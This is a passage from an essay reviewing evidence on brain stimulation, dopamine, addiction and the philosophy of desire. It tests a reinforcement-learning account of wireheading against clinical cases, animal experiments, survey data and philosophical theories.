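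Heath and Charles Moan described Heath's most famous patient, B-19, in a 1972 paper. During one three-hour session, B-19 pressed his button about 1,500 times, and he protested when the researchers took the device away. This is the human case that looks most like Olds's rats, but the study's purpose was to change the sexual orientation of B-19, who was gay. The researchers stimulated his brain while trying to interest him in women, and eventually arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute.

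Critics have objected to the aim of that study and to much of Heath's other work. Many of his patients had severe mental illnesses and depended on the hospital for their care, so it is doubtful that they could freely consent to brain surgery that was unlikely to help them. The ethical problems also weaken the evidence, because B-19 knew what his doctors hoped to see, and the people who reported his pleasure were also trying to produce it.

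Portenoy and colleagues (1986) reported a clearer case in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*. Surgeons had placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged other people to keep the device from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

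Her behaviour fits Gao's prediction better than anything in the animal experiments, except that she begged her family to hide the control. Someone whose whole brain had come to want the electrode would not have done that. Her earlier concerns were still strong enough to make her ask for help, but not to make her accept it for long.

Modern deep brain stimulation usually has much less dramatic effects. Surgeons have implanted electrodes in more than 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. The electrodes usually target regions that control movement, and doctors set the limits of the current. Most patients get some relief from their symptoms and feel no urge to turn the stimulation up, though some become elated or impulsive until a doctor adjusts it.

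Electrical stimulation near the centre of the reward system doesn't always make a person want ever more of it. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. As his doctor raised the voltage, he became happier, until he found the feeling overwhelming and preferred a lower setting. He later asked for a slightly higher voltage to be a little happier over the following weeks. His doctor declined, and he accepted the decision.

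Published reports of compulsive self-stimulation in people cover only a handful of patients. They show that it can happen, but not how often, because doctors are more likely to write about a patient who can't stop than about one who loses interest. The many uneventful implant operations don't establish the rate either, since most of those patients had electrodes in other parts of the brain and couldn't freely increase the current.

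### Parkinson's medication

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it with L-DOPA or with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. These drugs are meant to help patients move, but some patients who take them develop powerful new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex.

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub and colleagues, 2010) reports on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. At least one of these compulsions affected 17.1 per cent of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. Across all patients, 5.7 per cent had a problem with shopping, 5.0 per cent with gambling, 4.3 per cent with binge eating and 3.5 per cent with sexual behaviour.

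The researchers did not assign the drugs at random, so patients on agonists might have differed in other ways. For example, they were younger on average, and younger patients are more prone to these compulsions. But the difference in compulsion rates remained after the researchers adjusted for such factors, and the urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose. The drugs very probably cause many of these cases, though more than four in five patients on an agonist had none of the compulsions.

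One proposed explanation is that the drugs interfere with learning from losses. Dopamine neurons pause when an expected reward doesn't arrive, but an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the pause. Consider a bet that wins £1 with probability 0.3 and loses £1 with probability 0.7. A gambler who learns equally from good and bad surprises learns to value the bet at its true average, a loss of 40p. If bad surprises count only a quarter as much, the value V settles where 0.3(1 − V) = 0.25 × 0.7(1 + V), so the gambler values the bet at a gain of about 26p despite having seen every loss.

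These patients' medication acts on their reward system whatever they do. They develop new desires for casinos and shops rather than for the pills, so they haven't wireheaded in the usual sense. This fits Turner's and Byrnes's accounts of credit assignment.

A smaller group, probably a few per cent of patients at specialist clinics, come to want the medication itself, L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine. They take much more than they need to move well, even when it causes violent involuntary movements, and some hoard it or go from doctor to doctor to get more. Neurologists call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome.

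### Wanting more without enjoying it

Much of the interest in wireheading comes from the idea that surgery could give someone a lifetime of bliss, though Gao doesn't claim that an electrode would make people happy. The assumption is that whatever an animal works for must feel good. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued for decades that the brain handles "wanting", the pull that something exerts on behaviour, separately from "liking", the immediate pleasure of having it.

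Researchers can study liking in animals by watching their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these expressions to show that an electrode in the hypothalamus can make rats want food without making them like it more. Turning on the current made the rats eat eagerly. But when the researchers dripped sugar water into the rats' mouths with the current on, the rats showed no more signs of pleasure than usual and, if anything, more signs of disgust.

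Later work has linked wanting and liking to different brain chemistry. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) summarises evidence that changing dopamine levels has little effect on the facial signs of liking, but that opioids do affect them. Liking depends on a fairly fragile network that includes parts of the cortex, the lower striatum and the neighbouring ventral pallidum, while wanting depends on the more robust dopamine system.

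Dayan suggests why a learning agent might need both. Food takes a long time to digest, so an animal that waited for its gut to report on a meal would struggle to work out which actions deserved the credit. Pleasure provides an early estimate of what the food will turn out to be worth. He adds this estimate, φ, to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

If we ignore the V terms, the first taste of a sweet, unfamiliar food raises φ from 0 to 1, which gives an immediate error of 1. When the gut has finished with the food, φ returns to 0, which contributes −1. If the food was nutritious, r is 1 and the two cancel out, so the early estimate stands. If it contained nothing useful, r is 0 and the animal gets an error of −1, which cancels the credit from the taste. On this theory, pleasure is an estimate that the body can check later, but a laser or electrode that drives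 the dopamine neurons directly adds to δ with no later correction.

Some evidence suggests that wanting and liking are also separate in people. Evans and colleagues (2006) scanned the brains of Parkinson's patients who overused L-DOPA and patients who took it as prescribed. A dose released more dopamine in the lower striatum of those who overused it, and the amount released correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. The study was small. Heath's patient who kept pressing a frustrating button may have had a similar experience. Other patients did report pleasure, so stimulation can produce both wanting and pleasure, probably depending on which cells it reaches.

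A person could therefore come to crave stimulation from an electrode without enjoying it. One reason for her to refuse the electrode is to preserve her current goals. Another is the risk of craving without pleasure, which would matter even if she cared only about feeling good.

Gao is right that stimulation can create a strong desire for more stimulation where none existed before. This has happened repeatedly in rats and mice when the electrode or laser reached the right cells, and it has happened in a few human patients. But he goes too far in suggesting that the rest of the brain goes along with that desire. Many of the Geneva mice stopped when pressing began to hurt, and Portenoy's patient kept trying to get rid of her device even though she could not stop using it. In a reply to a commenter, Gao wrote more cautiously that the simple human learning algorithm "does in fact sometimes win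 out against the human". The evidence supports this weaker claim much better than a general prediction about anyone who accepts an electrode.

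## Is addiction a failure to foresee consequences?

Gao's explanation of addiction has two steps. A person fails to foresee what a drug will do to her and takes it, and her reward system then changes what she wants, so she keeps taking it. Either step could happen without the other. Someone might take a drug knowing how it would change her, or she might misjudge a drug and find afterwards that she doesn't like it.

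Addiction remains hard to define, as the neuroscientist David Redish (2021) explains in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*. Early definitions attributed it to a lack of will, and later ones described it as a disease. Most current definitions include taking a drug despite the serious harm it does. A theory based on learning has to explain why people do this, since harm should discourage an action just as reward encourages it.

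### A surprise that never wears off

The commuter stops learning from her roll once she fully expects it, because δ has fallen to 0. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what would happen if a drug prevented δ from ever reaching 0. Cocaine raises dopamine by direct chemical action, while nicotine and heroin do so indirectly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, a cocaine user's brain would get the "better than expected" signal even when the drug was exactly as good as she expected.

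Redish represented the extra dopamine with a term D:

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

Here "max" means the larger of the two quantities, so δ is never less than D, whatever the user expected. Suppose the drug gives the same reward as a roll (r = 1) and no later reward, D is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Number of uses | Value of a roll | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
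| 5 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 2.51 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.51 |

The drug's value passes 1 on the fifth use and then grows by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 with each use. If D were merely added to the reward, the value would level off at 1.5. Instead, it keeps growing because the max rule stops the user from learning that the drug is less rewarding than she expected. After 20 uses she expects 2.51 and gets a reward of 1, yet δ is still 0.5.

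Agents in Redish's model choose each action with a probability proportional to its value. If the alternative to the drug is an evening with friends, whose value stays at 2, the chance of choosing the drug is about 34 per cent after five uses, 56 per cent after 20 and 84 per cent after 100. By then the agent usually gives up a reward of 2 for the drug's reward of 1.

Redish set D at only 0.025 in his own simulations, so ordinary reward accounted for early drug use and the effect of D built up over hundreds of choices. Higher prices made the simulated agents choose drugs less often, but the reduction was only about half as large as for ordinary rewards. Redish compared this with studies of animals and people in which drug use falls when the price rises, but less than the use of other rewards does.

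The model formalizes Gao's claim that the reward system makes a person like the addictive thing more. But it doesn't address foresight, because its agents act on stored values without predicting how the drug will change those values.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value grows without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. He tried a version of the model in which each use of the drug weakens the effect of all rewards by 1 per cent. With the numbers in the table, the drug's value would then level off at about 10.5. Rolls and evenings with friends would also lose value, which resembles the loss of interest in ordinary pleasures that many heavy users describe.

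### Can cocaine become predictable?

According to the model, an experienced user should get two bursts of dopamine, one at the sight of something that predicts the drug and another from the drug itself. The monkeys trained with juice had only the first kind. Redish cited recordings from rats that had learned to associate a sound and light with cocaine. Both the signal and the cocaine raised their dopamine levels.

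He also predicted that blocking, the effect that Steinberg and colleagues overcame with a laser, would not occur with cocaine. If cocaine always produces a positive prediction error, a rat should learn that a second signal predicts cocaine even when the first signal already does.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this prediction in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. They trained rats with one signal for cocaine, then added a second. The first signal blocked learning about the second, much as it would have with food.

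Marks and colleagues (2010) found further evidence against the model in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*. Their rats pressed two levers for equally large doses of cocaine, and then the dose on one lever was cut. Under Redish's rule, δ can't be negative, so the value of that lever should have kept rising. Instead, the rats learned that the dose was smaller than expected, and their preference for that lever fell. Nicotine may work differently in some animals, since Jaffe and colleagues (2014) found no blocking in the rats that responded most strongly for it.

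These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that cocaine creates an error that learning can never cancel. Cocaine may simply act as a very large ordinary reward. If r were 10, the drug's value would level off at 10, blocking would work as usual, and a smaller dose would lower the value. The user would still want cocaine ten times as much as a roll. Gao's account requires only this strong preference, so the failure of Redish's prediction doesn't refute it.

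Cocaine may differ from the laser because it raises dopamine for many minutes, and so mimics a brief error signal less closely than a one-second pulse of light does.

Redish had moved to a broader theory by the time Marks and colleagues published their results. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) lists ten ways in which the brain's decision-making can go wrong. The 2004 model describes only one of them, excessive value in the habit system. Others include overvaluing the drug when planning, misjudging what situation one is in, and discounting the future too steeply. On this view, two people who use the same drug could be addicted for different reasons.

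The evidence that drugs change desire in people comes mainly from comparing users with non-users. *Prelude to Passion* describes how cocaine users' brains respond to drug pictures shown too briefly to notice. People who have never taken cocaine do not show the usual responses to cocaine cues, which suggests that users learned them. However, responding to a picture is different from deciding to buy cocaine.

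### Losing points without knowing why

Gao's first step requires people to miss consequences that they would mind if they foresaw them. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues studied this with an online game in *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021). In the game, 135 psychology students clicked on two planets, and each click had a 50 per cent chance of earning 100 points.

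After six minutes, clicking on one planet began to carry a 20 per cent chance of attracting a pirate ship, which stole a fifth of the player's points six seconds later. The other planet attracted only harmless ships. Over the next nine minutes, 43 students (32 per cent) learned to avoid the dangerous planet. The other 92 kept clicking on both, and on average they made no significant gain.

These 92 students disliked losing points as much as the successful players did, and they knew which kind of ship attacked. But they had not worked out that their own clicks on one planet were attracting it. The researchers could identify a student's group in 85 per cent of cases using only the student's beliefs about which planet led to attacks, compared with 68 per cent if they had guessed that every student had failed. *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel,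 Ma and colleagues, 2019) had already reported the same kind of failure in rats.

If ignorance of the cause is the whole problem, telling people the cause should solve it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues (*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 2023) tested this in three further experiments with students. After three rounds with pirates, the researchers told players which planet attracted the pirates, and players had to pass a short test on this before the final round. Zeng, Park and colleagues (*Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation*, 2025) repeated the procedure with people from 24 countries.

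| | 2023 experiments combined | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 404 | 267 |
| Learned from their losses | 104 (26%) | 70 (26%) |
| Changed once they knew the cause | 191 (47%) | 126 (47%) |
| Largely carried on anyway | 109 (27%) | 71 (27%) |

In both studies, about 64 per cent of the players who had not learned from experience changed how they played once they were given information. The researchers call the players who carried on "compulsive", but these players were not acting against their own judgement. When Zeng and colleagues asked them what strategy would have earned the most points, the players described roughly what they had been doing. They had partly accepted the explanation but had not changed their plans to match it.

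In the 2023 experiments, players who carried on after the explanation may have had some reason to doubt it. They had tended to gain points in the round before it, while those who changed had tended to lose points. But this accounted for only about 5 per cent of the difference between the groups.

The frequency of punishment made more difference. In one of the 2023 experiments, some players had a 10 per cent chance per click of attracting a ship that took 40 per cent of their points. Others had a 40 per cent chance of attracting one that took 10 per cent. The average loss per click was 4 per cent in both cases, but players were better at avoiding the frequent small losses. Those who faced rare large losses were more likely to keep clicking even after they knew the cause. Many of the dangers of drugs are also large but rare on any one occasion, such as an overdose from injecting heroin or a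 car crash after drinking.

However, the game differs greatly from addiction. When Zeng and colleagues retested 128 players six months later, most behaved as they had before, but their scores on a problem-drinking questionnaire did not help predict how they would play. Older players were also more likely to carry on, whereas drug dependence is most common in young adults. UNSW's *Knowing better, doing worse* (2025) links the older players' behaviour to a decline in the ability to adapt one's thinking. Gavan McNally, who worked on all of these studies, warned in Medical Xpress (2023) against treating the game as a small-scale version of real-life compulsion.

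### Reasons not to know

Drug users have usually been told about the harm drugs do, often by people who love them. In *Denial in Addiction* (2016), the philosopher Hanna Pickard argued that they may still not know that their own drug use is causing harm, which is the knowledge that matters for their decisions. A woman may accept that alcohol destroys marriages and yet blame her husband for the problems in her own. To tell whether her drinking caused them, she would have to judge how the marriage would have gone if she had been sober, which is hard even for an impartial observer. She also has a motive to get the answer wrong, because the truth would be painful and would give her a reason to stop.

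Denial therefore differs from the students' ignorance, since they gained nothing by misunderstanding the pirates. It also complicates Gao's picture of a policy that sometimes predicts badly. In Pickard's account, a person's desires affect what she is willing to predict, so a new desire for alcohol could itself prevent her from foreseeing its consequences.

Drugs may also damage foresight directly. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* describes rats that had given themselves cocaine and then went without it for four weeks. In a sensory preconditioning test, they did worse than rats that had worked for sugar, and an experimental drug restored their performance. If cocaine does the same to people, some of the poor foresight seen in addicted people is a result of their addiction rather than a cause.

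### Underestimating a craving

A person deciding whether to try a drug has to predict how strongly she will want it later. Badger and colleagues (2007) measured this kind of desire in people being treated for heroin addiction with buprenorphine, an opioid that relieves craving for heroin. Participants chose between cash and an extra dose. Those who were about to take their regular dose, and so were craving, valued an immediate extra dose at a median of $75, according to The Psychologist.

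Participants valued an extra dose, to be given five days later, at a median of $60 if they were craving when they chose and $35 if they had just taken their regular dose. Their need for the drug on that later day did not depend on when the researchers asked. The researchers concluded that addicted people underestimate craving when they aren't experiencing it, and suggested that the same mistake could lead people to try drugs despite warnings.

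The study had only 13 participants, all already addicted. They had years of experience with craving and still misjudged it, so people who have never felt it would probably do no better, though the study did not test first-time users.

Surveys of young smokers provide more direct evidence. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) cites figures for American high-school seniors who smoked. Of these, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of them had stopped by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, students who had expected to quit were about as likely to be still smoking (74 per cent) as those who had expected to continue (72 per cent).

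Smokers overestimate the risk of lung cancer, even though they underestimate how long they will want to smoke. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1990 that American smokers put a smoker's chance of getting lung cancer at 37 per cent on average, when the true figure was between 5 and 10 per cent. Gao's explanation is about how well people predict their desire to smoke, and the evidence supports him on that.

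### Choosing with open eyes

Some people seem to become addicted despite knowing the dangers. Doctors study what opioids do to the body and see the results in their patients, yet some become addicted to the drugs they prescribe. McLellan and colleagues (2008) studied American doctors in programmes that treated them for addiction and then tested their urine for years. Of the 647 who completed treatment and returned to work under supervision, about four-fifths had no positive test in five years. These doctors had a career to lose and knew that a relapse would probably be discovered. They already knew the dangers of opioids, so better information can't explain their recovery.

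*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, proposed that an addict can foresee everything that will happen to her and still choose to continue. In their model, the effects of past use build up in her body, making her worse off overall but the next dose more attractive. She knows this and considers her whole future when deciding whether to take it.

Suppose quitting smoking causes 10 units of misery this month and brings 1 unit of benefit in every later month. A smoker with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 values all the later benefits together at 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9, so she keeps smoking. A smoker with a factor of 0.95 values them at 19, so she quits at once. Both have the same accurate beliefs, but the one who keeps smoking cares less about the future.

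A smoker with this much foresight should cut down today if she learns that the price will rise next year, because a smaller habit will then be cheaper to maintain. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) found this pattern in American cigarette sales. But Auld and Grootendorst (2004) showed in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* that the same statistical method makes milk look addictive. So the sales figures are weak evidence that smokers plan ahead in this way, and the theory does not easily explain the teenagers who expected to quit.

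Redish considers addiction irrational because, in his model, the drug's value comes to exceed the reward it provides. He proposed testing his model against the rational theory by looking at how people respond to price. The rational theory, as he interprets it, predicts that drug users respond to price much as other buyers do, while his model predicts that they respond less and less as they gain experience.

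A person can also foresee the harm, care about it, and still give in. The psychologist George Ainslie has argued that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size A after a delay of t days is worth A ÷ (1 + kt), where k sets how steeply they discount. For example, a woman with a k of 1 might value a drink at 5 and a clear head for something important three days later at 10. A week before the drink, it is worth 5 ÷ 8 = 0.63 to her and the clear head is worth 10 ÷ 11 = 0.91, so she plans not to drink. On the evening itself, the drink is worth 5 and the clear head only 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she drinks.

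She is not mistaken about any fact. If she can foresee her own change of mind, she may keep no alcohol in the house or take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. Gao says that people outwit their reward circuitry in this way, by putting rewards out of reach. They need this strategy because knowing the consequences is not enough to stop them drinking when the drink is in front of them.

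### Something better than the drug

In many of the experiments that made drugs look irresistible, the animals had nothing else to do. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine into a vein and one that gave access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats could try both before choosing, and 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of increasing cocaine use reversed this preference.

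Cantin and colleagues (2010), from the same laboratory, later looked for exceptions. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* reports that fewer than 15 per cent of the rats with the heaviest past use preferred cocaine. These rats might correspond to the minority of people who become addicted. Redish's model is wrong about the other rats, because it predicts that after a long history of use they would value cocaine more than any ordinary reward.

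Companionship can also compete with drugs. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a dose of a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a minute with another rat. They overwhelmingly chose the other rat, even if they had earlier shown signs of addiction, such as continuing to take the drug despite shocks. When the researchers delayed the social contact or punished the rats for choosing it, more of them went back to the drug. Rats that had taken methamphetamine when the only alternative was an empty cage gave it up for a companion without gaining any foresight.

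*Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* describes a related effect in mice that had come to prefer the place where they received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place removed this preference and protected against its return, but four more cocaine sessions overcame the protection. Shifting the preference took four sessions in either direction, as one would expect if cocaine and social contact both change stored values through ordinary learning.

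Redish also cites experiments in which people choose cocaine less often when they are offered more money instead. Some clinics treat addiction this way, giving patients vouchers when their urine tests are drug-free. Vouchers help some patients, but they are not completely effective. Redish suggests that some patients have come to value the drug too highly for vouchers to outweigh it, and predicts that vouchers will work best early in an addiction.

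The largest natural experiment of this kind came from the Vietnam War. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 American soldiers who had left Vietnam in September 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium there, and about a fifth had become addicted. About half of the addicted men used heroin again after coming home. But only 5 per cent of the addicted men became addicted again within ten months of their return, and only 12 per cent did within three years, even counting brief relapses into addiction.

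Heroin in Vietnam was cheap, pure and easy to smoke, while at home it was expensive and illegal, and most users injected it. The men had also left behind the war, the boredom and the friends they had used it with. An RL agent should respond to such a change in much the same way, because the values it learns are tied to particular situations. A high value for heroin on an army base need not carry over to home. Redish's original model is harder to reconcile with the men who used heroin again without becoming addicted, since each new dose should have made the drug more attractive.

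### How many users become dependent

If a drug rewired everyone who failed to foresee its effects, most people who tried it would become addicted. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate how many people who tried a drug became dependent on it. Dependence here means a cluster of symptoms such as needing more of the drug, failing to cut down and giving up other activities for it.

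| Drug | Share of people who had ever used it who became dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

The figures count everyone who ever tried the drug, even once, and some younger users still had time to become dependent. Even so, they show that someone who tries cocaine expecting not to become dependent is usually right. Her forecast can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. To do better, she would need to know whether she was one of the 17 per cent who become dependent, and nobody can yet tell her that with any confidence.

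Most people who become dependent eventually recover. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used another American survey, of about 43,000 adults, to estimate the chance that a dependent person would go into remission at some point in their life.

| Drug | Estimated lifetime chance of remission | Time until half were in remission |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 84% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 91% | 14 years |
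| Cannabis | 97% | 6 years |
| Cocaine | 99% | 5 years |

These numbers are probably too optimistic. A household survey misses people who have died from drug use and many who are homeless or in prison. The lifetime figures also assume that current trends will continue, and some of the people in remission will have relapsed later. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that every dose strengthens the reward system's control over behavior.

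In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman takes the high rate of recovery as evidence that addicted people respond to incentives. Many stop around age 30, often without treatment, and say they did so because of a job, a child or money. But quitting when the incentives change doesn't show that a person was in full control before. Someone who stops drinking only when she might lose her children has a much stronger desire to drink than most people.

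### What better foresight would prevent

Better foresight would stop some people from ever trying a drug. The teenagers who expected to quit smoking might never have started if they had known how much they would want a cigarette at 23. Gao's explanation fits them well, because they misjudged how nicotine would change their desires.

Even so, a single use rarely causes addiction. In the example based on Redish's model, the drug becomes worth more than a roll only on the fifth use, and in life addiction often takes months or years to develop. A smoker therefore has to misjudge the next cigarette many times, with more evidence about herself each time. Badger's participants show how this could happen, because when their craving faded, so did their sense of how strong a future craving would be.

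Foresight helps someone much less once she is dependent. She may know how the drug is harming her and give that knowledge too little weight when the drug is within reach. Gao's second step helps explain her behaviour, because her learned desires now include the drug. But his claim that addiction happens when "your policy fails to model the consequences" no longer fits her, because she can predict them from experience. Ainslie's curve, or a very high learned value for the drug, explains her behaviour better than ignorance does.

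Other people keep using a drug because they have nothing better to turn to. A man with no job, no family nearby and constant pain might accurately predict the result of every dose and still prefer it to an evening without one. RL can account for his choice, since an agent's choices depend on the value of its alternatives. But Becker and Murphy's theory predicts the same thing, as would almost any theory in which people respond to their options. His circumstances explain most of his drug use, and changing them might help him more than teaching him about dopamine.

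## Whose desires are they, the reward system's or the person's?

A woman addicted to heroin may want the drug and also wish she didn't. Gao's answer to what the woman herself wants seems simple: she identifies with the trained part of her brain, so its learned desires are hers.

This doesn't settle her case, because if the reward system has trained her to want heroin, that desire now belongs to the trained part, as does her wish to be free of it. If her desires are whatever the trained part pursues, both are equally hers.

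### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed almost the same case in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting heroin, from second-order desires, about one's own desires. He called a second-order desire a second-order volition if it is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients. Because the doctor doesn't want to act on the craving, he has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

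Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and she wants to act on the desire to refrain. In wanting this, she identifies with that desire, and the craving becomes in some sense a force other than her own. A willing addict with the same craving would be sorry to lose it. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on a "wanton".

If Gao's "identify with" has this meaning, a woman refuses the electrode because she doesn't want to act on the desire it would create. This explains her refusal well without requiring the reward system to be something other than her. But identification in this sense no longer separates the trained part of the brain from the part that trains it, because she may reject a learned craving and endorse an innate drive, such as the tenderness she feels when her baby cries.

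Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, and asked why they should have special authority to represent the person. The addict's wish to be rid of her craving might come from years of her parents' disapproval, and she might also wish she were less hard on herself. Frankfurt later replied that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person commits herself to a desire without reservation. RL can't settle which desires are the person's own, because reward could have trained the craving, the wish to lose it and the commitment.

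### Desire as a state of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) reverses Gao's picture. On his theory, a person desires something for its own sake if her reward system treats it as a reward. A reward here is anything that triggers reinforcement learning, whether or not it feels good. Schroeder developed the theory further with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

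According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held rival theory is that a desire is a disposition to act, so Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's objection to this view. Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man doesn't seem to want the radios on.

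Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then on Schroeder's theory he wanted the smile, or something it signifies, such as her approval. He has this desire even when he is asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised.

Schroeder locates desires in both of the parts of the brain that Gao distinguishes. According to a review of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he identifies desires with two kinds of representation that can drive the dopamine neurons. Representations of things in the world are in the cortex, which Gao counts as trained, while representations of the body's needs are in the hypothalamus, which belongs to the reward system. The reviewer thinks Schroeder gives the second kind too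 large a role. On Schroeder's theory, a hungry child who reaches for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping her blood sugar and other bodily quantities at the right level, but it seems more natural to say that she wants the roll itself.

People and animals that lack dopamine provide some support for the theory. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that people with Parkinson's disease lose motivation, and that rodents genetically engineered to lack working dopamine starve unless someone feeds them or gives them a stimulant. This is also a problem for Gao's analogy. An engineer can switch off the algorithm that trained a game-playing program and the program will play as well as before, but a brain without dopamine loses much more than its ability to learn. However, as the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, dopamine may be necessary for acting on desires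 without being where all desires reside.

### How strongly does the addict want heroin?

Suppose taking heroin gives the unwilling addict a reward of 1, but her reward system predicts 3 when she sees it. Staying sober to look after her son gives a reward of 2, which her reward system predicts correctly. She takes the heroin because its predicted reward is higher.

Arpaly and Schroeder identify a mother's desires with the reward she receives, so her desire for heroin has a strength of 1 and her desire to look after her son has a strength of 2. Her drive towards heroin has a strength of 3, but 2 of those units come from a false prediction, which they don't count as desire. When she takes heroin, she therefore acts against what she wants most. They use this to explain why people tend to be a little less harsh on a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car to take cocaine than on one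 who does it to watch a football match.

Pober keeps the link between desire and the reward system but identifies desire with predicted reward, so on his view her desire for heroin has a strength of 3. In one of his examples, Homer loved a certain chocolate bar as a child. Years later he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer didn't want the bar, though he may have wanted the taste he remembered. Pober thinks Homer plainly wanted the bar. He also argues that a desire has to come before the action it causes, whereas received reward comes afterwards.

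Arpaly and Schroeder rejected this option because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The difference is that if it rains, a person should give up the belief but needn't give up the desire.

| Account | Strength of her desire for heroin | Is the desire her own? |
|---|---|---|
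| Gao | 3 | Yes, because it belongs to the trained part of her brain |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | 1 | Yes, but most of her drive towards heroin isn't desire |
| Pober | 3 | Yes, all of it |
| Frankfurt | 3 | Not fully, because she doesn't want to act on it |

Arpaly and Schroeder's answer depends on a prediction that experience fails to correct. The cocaine experiments count against this, since rats did learn when a dose was smaller than they expected. Arpaly and Schroeder rely on findings by Berridge and Robinson, who interpret those findings as changes in "wanting" rather than as predictions of reward. If Berridge and Robinson are right, Pober's number is closer to the truth, though "prediction" may be the wrong word.

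Arpaly and Schroeder also argue that habit, not desire, drives much of what addicts do. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* doubts this, because people can often overcome a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it. The reviewer also doesn't see why an intense craving would show anything except a very strong desire.

Under the reward theory, the addict's wish not to want heroin is also a desire. She might want to lose the craving for her son's sake, or a morning without craving might be rewarding in itself. Either way, the conflict is between two things her reward system treats as rewards, rather than between her and her reward system.

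This makes it hard to explain why she can use self-control on behalf of one desire and not the other. The reviewer suggests that people may have a second kind of desire, which comes from judging what would be best and not from reward. *Addiction between compulsion and choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) offers a way to describe her struggle without deciding where all her desires are. People have little influence over what they see, but they can often control what they do about it. Similarly, they may be unable to control their dopamine system but still have some control over how it affects their actions. This fits the patient who asked her family to hide the control for her electrode.

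### A picture as a reward

Gao's division also requires the reward system to compute reward without much help from the part it trains. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*. Volunteers in a brain scanner repeatedly chose between options and learned which ones tended to succeed. In one condition, success earned points. In the other, the researchers began each trial by showing two abstract images and labelling one as the goal, and a choice succeeded if the goal image appeared afterwards. The images were new on every trial, so the volunteers had not learned to associate them with anything good.

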